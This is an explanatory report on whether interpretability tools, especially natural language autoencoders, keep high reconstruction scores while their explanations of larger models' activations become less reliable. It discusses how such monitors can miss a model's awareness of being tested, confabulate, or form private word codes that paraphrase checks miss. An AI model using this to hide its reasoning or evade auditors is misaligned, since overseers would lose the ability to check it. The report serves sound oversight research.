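# Do interpretability tools fail unnoticed on larger models? Reconstruction quality and the reliability of explanations

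## The tools, the reconstruction score and the question

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone with full access to one can record every number it computes, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. Interpretability researchers build tools that turn these numbers into something a person can understand.

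Several of these tools have a built-in reconstruction score. The tool compresses part of the model's internal state into a short code or text, a second component rebuilds the state from it, and the developer measures how closely the result matches the original. The score is appealing largely because it needs no human labels and works on a model of any size. But users want reliable explanations, and an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee them. The question is whether the score can stay high while the explanations become less reliable as the model under study grows.

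### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes one activation for each token position. An activation is a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. It depends on all the text up to that position, so it can carry information about the topic, the grammar, the likely next word or the kind of person who wrote the text. The target model is the model whose activations a researcher wants to explain.

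The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe, which detects one property that the researcher chooses in advance. The researcher collects activations from texts labelled for that property, such as positive and negative film reviews, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for an activation h from a positive review and near 0 for one from a negative review. (The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.) Fitting a probe requires these labels but no reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) contrasts the score that a probe outputs with the readable text that some newer tools output.

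A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels for its training. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a restricted code, and in an SAE the restriction is that only a few units of the code may be active at once. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, built at OpenAI, the two halves compute

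z = TopK(W_enc(h − b)) and ĥ = W_dec z + b,

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The reconstruction ĥ is therefore a weighted sum of k directions from a large learned dictionary, plus a constant. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ. The dictionaries are big because researchers suspect that a model stores many more features than an activation has dimensions, as overlapping directions. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million entries.

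A person or another language model still has to label each direction by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes this step as the slowest and least reliable. An SAE's reconstruction score applies only to the dictionary, not to the labels.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) write a prompt containing placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive, and add the target model's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholder positions. They train the oracle on three kinds of task: questions about the instructions the target model received at the start of a conversation, yes/no classification, and predicting up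 to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. The last task resembles reconstruction, but the oracle must recover text, and no step rebuilds the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a weakness called text inversion, in which an oracle may recover the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. An evaluator can hardly distinguish this from reading the target model's internal state.

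Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) encodes an activation and then reconstructs it, but its code is English text. A verbalizer turns the activation into a few short passages, and a reconstructor turns that text alone back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Anthropic, which develops Claude, has used it in pre-release audits of its own models, according to the company's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Developers thus train SAEs and NLAs on reconstruction, whereas they train probes and oracles on known answers. The NLA bears more directly on the question about scores than the SAE does, because the user reads the same text that the reconstructor uses.

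### Training a natural language autoencoder

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model, which stays frozen. The verbalizer is a complete copy. It receives a fixed prompt with one special token, and the researchers replace that token's input vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer the activations come from. It processes the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction ĥ.

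Plain copies do badly at this. The verbalizer has never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word, and it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut snippets of text at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to there. They use a deliberately leading prompt, which tells Claude to name the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Because Claude receives only the text and not the activation, its summaries are guesses at what the target model might be computing, and the researchers concede that this brings unknown biases into the method.

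The verbalizer and the reconstructor are then trained together, so each adapts to the other. For each activation h, the verbalizer samples a group of explanations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) follows the same recipe on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and uses groups of eight. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector ĥ, and the verbalizer's reward is the negative squared error, −‖h − ĥ‖². Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then makes the better explanations in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely. In the same step, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression: it takes the sampled explanations as given and adjusts its weights slightly to bring its output closer to h.

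A Kullback–Leibler penalty, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, also discourages the verbalizer's choice of words from drifting from what it was after the warm start. These precautions were taken because, in some early runs without the warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction score went up. The warm start and the penalty produce the readable English, since the reconstruction objective has no term for readability or truth.

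### The reconstruction score

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation over the whole collection, so the denominator is the error of a lazy tool that ignores its input and always guesses the mean. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and guessing the mean gives 0. Take four activations with only two numbers each, whose mean is (0, 0):

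| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared error of guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.8 | 1 |

The average error is 0.3, compared with 1 for the guess, so the FVE is 0.7. Even so, the reconstruction loses nearly all of the fourth activation. The FVE doesn't show this because it is an average over the whole collection. It also compares only vectors, so the wording of an explanation affects the score only through the vector that the reconstructor produces from it.

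An FVE of 0.7 is realistic. The warm start alone typically brings an NLA to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the score for Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, rose from 0.38 to 0.71 after a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end processors.

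Papers on SAEs often report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained, which *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) defines as Var(h − ĥ)/Var(h). Converting between the two is easy, but comparing figures from different papers is harder because the result depends on which tokens the researchers count. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for the same SAEs both over all tokens and over content tokens only. For one SAE at layer 12 of the small model Gemma-2-2B, the published numbers convert to an FVE of 0.76 over all tokens and 0.70 over content tokens. At layer 6 of the same model, the gap is about 0.01. Some researchers also use a different scale. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) rescales cosine similarity so that 0 is the average match between a reconstruction and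 the wrong activation, so a score of 0.8 on that scale is not an FVE of 0.8. Comparing a small target model with a large one therefore requires using the same scale and the same choice of tokens for both.

### What "reliable" can mean

Researchers use the word for at least four properties of an explanation, and the tests for them differ.

An NLA explanation usually contains claims about the text that the target model was reading, and a checker can compare these with the text. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the explanation included the false claim that the text referred to a particular source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". A fluent, on-topic but false claim like this is a confabulation. Claim accuracy is the share of checkable claims that are true. A language model extracts and judges the claims, and it makes some errors.

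A claim is *grounded* if the reconstruction depends on it. To test this, Dingeto changes one claim in the explanation to a false alternative, leaves the rest alone, runs both versions through the reconstructor and records how far the score drops. The claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. A claim can be true without being grounded, because the reconstructor may not use it. It can also be grounded but false, if the two halves of the NLA have come to use that wording as a signal for something else.

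Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful when the role it assigns to an internal state is the role that state really plays in producing the output. Their benchmark is an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the answer "Austin" appeared. When the researchers suppressed it and put a feature for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The intervention tested a prediction of the explanation and could have refuted it, which no comparison with the input text could do. Denamganaï similarly distinguishes truths about the input, truths determined by the hidden state, and truths about the whole process, such as what the model plans or intends. Only the first kind can be checked against a transcript, but people who want to oversee a model mostly care about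 the last.

*Help in predicting behaviour.* A useful explanation should let its reader predict what the model will do in a case the reader has not seen. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names, "max" and "min", misled it. If so, neutral names should remove the error, and with the names "a" and "b" it occurred once in 30 attempts. To score a tool, the researchers give its output to another language model, which must predict whether such an edit changes the behaviour. The uplift is the difference between this predictor's success with the tool's output and its success with only the transcript. The paper states explicitly that explanations in this sense are claims about behaviour, with no commitment about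 the internal computation.

Similar tests can measure different things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show a model a series of multiple-choice questions, each with a small square beside one option, and test whether the NLA's text correctly reports that the square marks the right answer. Bazzani and Mossing use nearly the same material but study the model's behaviour. They put the square beside a wrong option in the last question and ask whether the model would have answered differently without it. A tool could pass one test and fail the other, so a finding that explanations "became less reliable" is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

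### Unnoticed failure and three kinds of growth

In this report, a tool fails unnoticed if its explanations become less reliable as the target model gets larger, but its reconstruction score and the plausibility of its explanations do not fall. Plausibility is how believable the explanations are to a reader who cannot check them. Reliability is measured with held-out checks, which use cases that played no part in training or tuning the tool. Researchers measure all three quantities on target models of several sizes.

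Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team builds an NLA for each of three models in one family, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. FVE is 0.7 every time, readers find the explanations equally convincing, and the uplift in predicting behaviour is 12, 7 and 1 percentage points. That would be an unnoticed failure. If FVE had slid from 0.7 to 0.5 along the way, the team would have had a warning. And if the uplift had been 1 point at all three sizes, the tool would simply be weak, with no sign that size matters. (Even the falling uplift would need a second look. A stronger reader of plain transcripts leaves a tool less to add, and Bazzani and Mossing find that Claude Opus 4.8 infers the native language of an essay's writer or the period of a book from the text far better than Qwen3-8B does.)

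"Scale" in this literature can refer to the size of the target, the size of the tool or the length of the tool's training, and confusing them leads to mistakes. When the target grows and the SAE stays the same size, the reconstruction score gets worse. Gao and colleagues held the number of active directions constant and found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. A developer would notice the worse score and naturally enlarge the dictionary until it recovered, at which point both the target and the tool would have changed. Gao and colleagues warn against reading too much into the improvement, because a larger dictionary is a looser bottleneck. An infinitely wide dictionary with a single active direction per activation could reconstruct everything perfectly and still be of no interest.

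With SAEs, researchers can vary the size of the tool separately from the size of the target model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers a whole model family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Researchers can choose a dictionary size for each model. The standard NLA recipe doesn't allow this, because the verbalizer and reconstructor are copies of the target. A larger target therefore comes with a larger and more fluent tool, and a change in the explanations could come from the target or the tool.

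Longer training changes the size of neither the target nor the tool. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 500 iterations. Every evaluation improved over the first 100. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising but two evaluations declined, one on naming a plausible method behind an answer to a mathematics problem and the other on identifying the period of a book excerpt. The score can therefore rise while the text becomes less useful, even within a single training run. All of these runs used the same 8-billion-parameter target, so they do not show whether the gap would be wider on a larger one.

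## Theory: why a good reconstruction can come with a false explanation

An NLA can reconstruct activations well and still mislead its user. It may omit something important, give a false account of an activation it has correctly identified, or use a word with a meaning that only its reconstructor can decode. Simple mathematics shows that all three failures are possible, but it is much harder to tell from theory whether they get worse in larger models.

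### Content that barely affects the score

Suppose an activation is the sum of independent parts, such as one for the topic of the text and one for the last token, and that these parts lie at right angles to each other. Variances and squared errors then simply add up. If part i carries a share sᵢ of the variance and the tool recovers a fraction rᵢ of it, then

FVE = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

Here are invented shares for a small and a larger target model:

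| Part of the activation | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 70% | 70% |
| Last token | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| "I am being tested" | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Everything else, in many tiny parts | 5% | 5% |

The tool for the small model conveys the first three parts perfectly, so its FVE is 0.700 + 0.245 + 0.005 = 0.950. The tool for the larger model drops every part with a share below 0.2%, so it never reports the test, yet its FVE is 0.700 + 0.249 = 0.949. A difference of 0.001 would be unlikely to worry a developer, because the choice of which tokens to count can change the score by far more.

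The formula is exact under these assumptions, but it is a conjecture that real tools drop content in order of variance and that content about tests has such a small share. Real features also overlap, so their errors don't simply add up.

A feature can account for a small share of the variance because it is rare or because it is weak. If a feature shifts the activation by a vector of length a and is present in a fraction p of activations, its variance is p(1 − p)a². When the total variance is 1, a feature with a = 1 that is present in one activation in 1,000 has a share of about 0.1%, and so does a feature with a = 0.063 that is present half the time. The FVE is the same whichever feature is left out, but leaving out the rare, strong one ruins the reconstruction on the few activations that contain it, while leaving out the common, weak one makes every reconstruction slightly worse.

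An NLA's verbalizer is rewarded on one activation at a time, so mentioning a strong feature raises the reward substantially whenever that feature is present, even if it is rare. A rare feature gives the verbalizer few training examples, but the incentive to mention it exists. Mentioning a weak feature never raises the reward much. SAEs handle rare features less well than NLAs because each feature needs a permanent entry in a finite dictionary, whereas an NLA can use existing English words for a rare feature such as being tested. The variance argument is therefore strongest for SAEs, and for NLAs it is strongest when the neglected content is weak.

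Weak content can still drive behaviour because the later layers of the target model multiply the activation by weight matrices, which can amplify a direction with very little variance. In the larger model above, the 0.1% could determine whether the model refuses a request.

The argument predicts omissions, not false statements, but people also draw conclusions from what an explanation leaves out. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who believes that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts will clear the model because none of the explanations look suspicious.

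### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation that makes two claims about a state, that it fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state, since apologetic vocabulary locates it among the possible activations. The second describes what the state does. If the reconstructor can already rebuild the activation from the first claim, deleting the second doesn't change the reconstruction. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, matters only to the extent that the new words move the reconstructed vector.

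A standard result about squared error supports this. The best possible reconstructor outputs the average of all the activations for which the verbalizer would write a given text:

ĥ(z) = E[h | z].

If a clause has no statistical relation to the activation once the rest of the text is known, this average is the same with or without it, so a false clause of this kind is not penalised. If the clause does have such a relation, that relation improves the reconstruction, whatever the words mean. This is proved only for an ideal reconstructor. With a real one, an unusual clause may make the reconstruction slightly worse.

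Characterizing words sometimes change the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet that it would normally finish with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit references in the NLA's explanation to mouse references, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but deny that it validates the score. The word "mouse" corresponds to a different region of activation space, and a false description that corresponded to the same region would have scored just as well. The evidence that the state affected the rhyme came from steering the model and observing what it wrote.

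There is also some evidence that truth helps reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld interpret this ordering as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text, and that true claims help more because they are usually the closest. The data fit that interpretation, but they also fit a reconstructor that responds weakly to truth itself. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment doesn't test claims about what the model is trying to do.

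Denamganaï explains the distinction using referential games, in which a speaker sends a message about something and a listener acts on it. In training, the listener rebuilds one activation from the message, whereas in oversight it has to decide which of several accounts of the same activation is true. Training never includes a rival account, so the verbalizer is not trained to rule one out. Denamganaï conjectures that an NLA can be optimal at the training game and still be uninformative in the oversight game, and states the conjecture in four forms without proving any of them.

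The weakest form of the claim is that a good reconstruction can sometimes come with a false explanation, and a toy example is enough to show this. Suppose the verbalizer writes a unique name for each activation, followed by a sentence about the model's purpose, and the reconstructor uses only the name. Reconstruction is then perfect whether the sentence is true or false, so comparing reconstruction scores cannot distinguish the two.

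A quantitative form covers accounts that differ in only a few words. Let AUC be the probability that the true account scores higher than a false rival, so that 0.5 is chance. Then

AUC ≤ 1/2 + CLw / (σ√(2π)),

where w is the fraction of words that differ, L limits how fast the reconstruction can turn as words change, σ is the spread of the scores and C is a constant. If the rival changes one word in fifty, w is 0.02 and the bound stays near chance unless L is large. The calculation is short once one grants its two assumptions, a smooth reconstructor and Gaussian noise. The first is open to doubt, because "tested" and "not tested" differ by a single word and a capable language model could react sharply to it. Denamganaï's own lineup experiment, on one model with 7 billion parameters, came out close to chance.

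In the version that Denamganaï considers most explanatory, which connects directly to the variance argument, an optimal NLA's explanation can carry only a limited amount of information about which account is true. The limit depends on how much the relevant content contributes to the reconstruction error. If the content contributes nothing, the explanation need not carry any information about the truth. The most ambitious version is that almost every optimal NLA fails in this way. Denamganaï suspects that this version is false, because truth and reconstruction go together in some kinds of data.

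### Words with a private meaning

The verbalizer and the reconstructor learn together, so they can come to use words in ways that differ from their ordinary meanings. Suppose an NLA's explanations correctly state when the target model registers that it is being tested. If we swapped the words "tested" and "deployed" in everything the verbalizer writes, and had the reconstructor swap them back before processing the text, the reconstructed vectors and the FVE would stay the same, but every statement about testing would be false.

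The same trick works for any one-to-one recoding of the text. This proves that the reconstruction objective alone can't favour a word's ordinary meaning over any other, but not that training will ever arrive at a swapped code. Denamganaï traces the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a signal's meaning is just the convention its users settle into. A verbalizer learns its conventions with a reconstructor, but the human who reads its explanations took no part in setting them.

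In the extreme case, the explanations would be gibberish that only the reconstructor can decode, and anyone would notice. Fluent English in which a few phrases have changed meaning is more worrying because it is harder to notice. Researchers usually look for hidden codes by paraphrasing or translating an explanation and checking whether the reconstruction score drops. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes this way. This test can detect information hidden in the choice or order of words, but it would miss the swap above if the reconstructor had learned to treat every phrase about deployment as a sign of testing, because a paraphrase of "deployed" still means deployed. Someone has to compare the explanation's claim with the facts to catch this error.

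### What keeps the text honest in practice

These arguments mostly concern the reconstruction objective, but nobody trains an NLA on that alone. An explanation has fewer than 500 tokens, while the activations come from longer texts, so the verbalizer can't copy out everything the target model read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that describing the model's internal processing may therefore be more useful than quoting the text. The warm start and the penalty also discourage the verbalizer from inventing its own language.

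This is a good reply to the worry about gibberish, but it is weaker against small falsehoods, because the penalty is on unlikely words and a false word is often a likely one. A rough calculation with invented probabilities shows the difference. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer would have written the false word "deployed" at some point with probability 0.3, and the trained one always writes it. In the usual form of the penalty, that word adds ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. An explanation made of 200 gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the warm-started verbalizer, would add 200 × ln(10,000), or about 1,840.

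If anything, a length limit makes omissions more likely, because a sentence about a weak feature takes up space that the verbalizer could use for the topic. The warm start doesn't guarantee that explanations are true, because its summaries are guesses.

If the reconstructor noticeably penalised false claims, longer training should have reduced them. But in the NLAs for three Claude models, the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that training doesn't directly encourage confabulation. That seems fair, but improving the reconstruction didn't remove the confabulation either. The researchers expect that enough optimisation would eventually turn the explanations into a hidden code, although they haven't seen this in their warm-started runs.

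### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions for calling an explanation faithful, which help to show what the reconstruction score misses. Its authors work at Guide Labs, which builds models meant to be interpretable from the start. The conditions apply to explanations that assign a numerical contribution to each input token or concept.

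*Agreement* means that the explanation predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Let ℓ be the logit of an output token, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If the explanation implies a change of Δ̂ℓ and the intervention produces a change of Δℓ, agreement requires

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

for a tolerance ξ chosen in advance. Say an explanation implies that removing the "I am being tested" feature will lower the logit of a refusal by 2. With a tolerance of 0.5, a measured drop of 1.9 confirms it and a drop of 0.1 refutes it.

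*Validity* means that the intervention puts the model in a kind of state that its training covered. Deleting a word by replacing its vector with zeros, for instance, may produce an input unlike any in the training data. The output then reflects how the model handles unusual inputs and is little evidence of the word's importance. Guide Labs addresses this by hiding random words throughout training, so that the model is trained on inputs with missing words.

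Reconstruction involves no intervention on the target model, so a high FVE can't establish either condition. Madsen and colleagues argue that SAEs violate agreement because the geometry of a reconstruction doesn't imply a causal role. It's fair to say that SAE training doesn't guarantee agreement, but their claim is too strong for individual features, some of which do pass an intervention test.

NLA explanations are also difficult to test, since a sentence such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" doesn't predict a particular number. An evaluator must first turn it into a prediction about behaviour. Šekrst and Geld propose a quick procedure for this. The evaluator edits the characterizing clause, reconstructs a vector from both the original and the edited text, and compares the two. If the vectors are the same, the score doesn't support the clause, and the evaluator should mark it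 as unverified. If they differ, the evaluator adds the difference to the target model's activation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the clause implies.

The rhyme experiment followed much the same steps, and it also shows why validity is hard to establish. Some of the steered completions were odd, including one about a mouse "in a house of a cat", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the edit didn't produce a fully coherent new plan. When they replaced the activation outright with the edited reconstruction, the rhyme didn't change. Such a failure could mean that the explanation was false, the reconstruction was poor, or the edited state was too unusual for the model to use.

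An explanation can meet both conditions and still have a misleading label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an internal variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The numbers may predict the effect of every intervention correctly even though the label omits gender. Their definition of an inherently interpretable model therefore also requires, among other things, that the description be accurate and that the explained parts cover a minimum share of the model's prediction. They measure coverage on the output, so a feature that accounts for 0.1% of the variance but has a large effect on a refusal would count heavily.

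### What theory predicts about size

In the worked example, the tool stopped reporting the test because the feature's share fell below the tool's threshold, the smallest share it could convey. Larger target models could change both the share and the threshold. Explanations get worse if the shares of important features shrink faster than the threshold, and better if the threshold shrinks faster. If the threshold had been 0.05% instead of 0.2%, the tool for the larger model would have reported the test, at an FVE of 0.950.

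The main reason to expect shrinking shares is that a more capable model probably distinguishes more things, many of them rare. The closest thing to a theory of this is *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), which analyzes how an SAE divides its N dictionary entries among features. In its model, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and training assigns entries where they reduce the total loss most.

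If every feature is simply present or absent, each needs only one dictionary entry. An SAE with N entries then learns the N most common features and misses the rarer ones, and its loss falls in proportion to N^−α. In this benign case, enlarging the dictionary steadily adds rarer features.

The trouble comes from features with a continuous range of values, called feature manifolds. An example is a feature whose values form a circle, as the days of the week might. An SAE can cover the circle with a few entries, or with dozens that each handle a small arc, and every extra entry lowers the loss slightly. Suppose the loss on such a feature falls as n^−β when it receives n entries. If β is greater than α, the number of features the SAE discovers still grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, common manifolds keep absorbing new entries, and the number of discovered features grows only as

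N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a dictionary 1,000 times larger finds only about 316 times as many features, even though the loss keeps improving. In one simulation with a single manifold, an SAE with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

These results follow mathematically from assumptions that Michaud and colleagues acknowledge are doubtful. The assumptions require each entry to serve only one feature and different features to lie at right angles, and real SAEs violate both requirements. The true values of α and β are also unknown. When the researchers trained small SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the problem didn't appear. If real features vary in the same way, manifolds may be harmless.

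The theory also describes a growing SAE on a fixed set of activations. Applying it to a growing target model requires an assumption about how the frequencies and shapes of features change with the target's size, which the theory doesn't include. Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, which is consistent with a longer tail of rare features but doesn't prove it. The theory applies even less directly to NLAs, because they have no dictionary.

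The verbalizer's fluency is the other reason for pessimism. The verbalizer is a copy of the target model, so it gets better at guessing as the target grows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it could draw inferences beyond what the activation encodes. Denamganaï adds that the two models share background assumptions, which makes it hard to tell a reading of the activation from a guess. A stronger verbalizer would guess the details of a text correctly more often, so claim accuracy could rise even if the tool extracted nothing more from the activation. Its guesses about the target's purposes would also become more convincing, but they would be least reliable when the target was behaving unusually, which is when an auditor most needs them to be right. This argument is plausible, but nobody has derived it from a formal model.

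The same growth in ability could make explanations better. A stronger verbalizer can fit more information into 500 tokens, and a stronger reconstructor can respond more sharply to one changed word, which means a larger L in Denamganaï's bound. A larger L allows better discrimination between true and false accounts but doesn't guarantee it, because the bound is only an upper limit.

Larger models might also have cleaner concepts, which would be easier to put into words. Madsen and colleagues report that this happened in the models they trained. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the models got better at recognising concepts that an automated system had labelled in the text, and more of each prediction passed through those concepts. But these models contain a special module for concepts, and their training explicitly rewarded its use. Ordinary language models get no such training, so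 this result doesn't show whether their concepts become cleaner or more tangled with size. The claim also comes from the developer, and the flagship model has only 8 billion parameters.

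## Controlled experiments on a single model

Theory shows that a good reconstruction can come with a false explanation, but not how often this happens in a trained NLA. To find out, researchers keep the target model fixed and change one other thing, such as the warm-start text, a claim in a finished explanation or the length of training. Most of these experiments use Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with a publicly available trained NLA.

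### Training on false descriptions

During the warm start, an NLA learns to write explanations by imitating Claude's summaries. To test how much it matters whether those summaries are true, one group of researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the instructions given to Claude. For the ordinary NLA, Claude described the features of a text that would help to predict the next word. For the other, Claude identified the same features and then wrote related false statements. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Both NLAs then went through the same reinforcement learning.

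The researchers collected explanations for 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and scored each one against the text. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, so their measure corresponds to claim accuracy.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's descriptions, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
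| Claim accuracy after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claim accuracy of the finished NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed nearly the whole gap in FVE, but the ordinary NLA still made about eleven times as many true claims. A developer would not have noticed the problem from an FVE of 0.68. The same recipe reaches 0.75 with five times as many documents, so the amount of data affected the score more than the truth of the warm start did. The ordinary NLA's claim accuracy also fell by almost two thirds during reinforcement learning, the stage that directly optimises reconstruction.

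One reason is that a few words account for most of the score. These explanations usually have three paragraphs, and the last one describes the final token of the text. Claude almost always quoted the final word correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods. Removing the last paragraph ruins the reconstruction, whereas removing the other two barely changes it. An NLA trained using only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions reached an FVE of 0.67. Reinforcement learning may have moved some information about the topic into that paragraph, but a short explanation was enough for a good score.

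One of the test texts was about exercise machines and broke off mid-word at "exer". Both NLAs identified the subject and quoted "exer" correctly. The ordinary NLA also described programmes for elderly and disabled people, and the one with the false warm start described a book, neither of which appears in the text. The correct details let the reconstructor produce a good vector, but an auditor could have read them in the transcript.

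Bazzani and Mossing found something similar on Qwen3-8B. They trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the source text instead of an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, and its explanations copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with about 3 for the ordinary NLA. Much of a good FVE can therefore come from information about the last few words.

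False statements can also carry information. Claude's false statements depended on the text, so a reconstructor could learn that a false claim about Portuguese fishing villages tends to appear with texts about crafts. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.68 came from such patterns and how much from the correctly quoted final token.

Reinforcement learning did remove text unrelated to the activation. In another run, the researchers added the same sentence to every one of Claude's summaries: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 100 of 780 training iterations. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, only 0.6% of explanations mentioned the city after 200 iterations. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a fixed sentence used up some of them without giving the reconstructor any information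 about a particular activation. Training for reconstruction therefore pushed the verbalizer to drop irrelevant text, but put little pressure on it to correct false statements that varied with the input.

No developer would deliberately train on false summaries, and the experiment compares single runs on a small training set. Even the better NLA was poor. The one Anthropic trained for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims much more often, though its FVE is lower. The result is best read as a test of FVE, which failed to distinguish two tools of very different accuracy on the same target model.

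### Changing one claim at a time

The false warm start affected every claim at once. Dingeto tested claims individually, using the publicly available NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model picked out the specific claims and wrote a false alternative for each.

The unedited explanations scored 0.84 on Dingeto's rescaled cosine measure. Yet only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims were grounded, meaning that replacing them with a false alternative lowered the score by more than 0.05. The result doesn't depend much on this threshold, as the share was 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Random variation in the score was mostly smaller than 0.02.

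The quality of the edits matters more. Dingeto tried two language models as editors. One produced valid edits only 68% of the time and often rewrote the surrounding text too. These extra changes made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. The figures above come from the other editor, which produced valid edits 99% of the time.

The true share of grounded claims is probably higher than 2%, because the test isn't very sensitive. Dingeto checked this by adding candidate topics to explanations and ranking them by reconstruction score. This procedure recovered the correct topic, which was known to be present in the activation, only 28% of the time. If the main test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 2% ÷ 0.28, or 7%. This estimate is rough at best, because ranking added topics differs from editing existing claims. The main test could also miss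 a grounded claim that the explanation repeats, because changing a detail in one place leaves it intact elsewhere.

Many of the specific facts may be missing from the activation. Dingeto trained linear probes to recover them from a single position, and the probes were about 6% accurate after correcting for chance. Accuracy for the general topic was about 18%, and it rose to 50% when the probe received an average over many positions. If a name isn't in the activation, the verbalizer has to guess it, and the reconstructor has nothing to check the guess against. Some of the missing facts appeared in later layers, but even at layer 27 the target model's output weights ranked only a tenth of them among the 50 most likely words.

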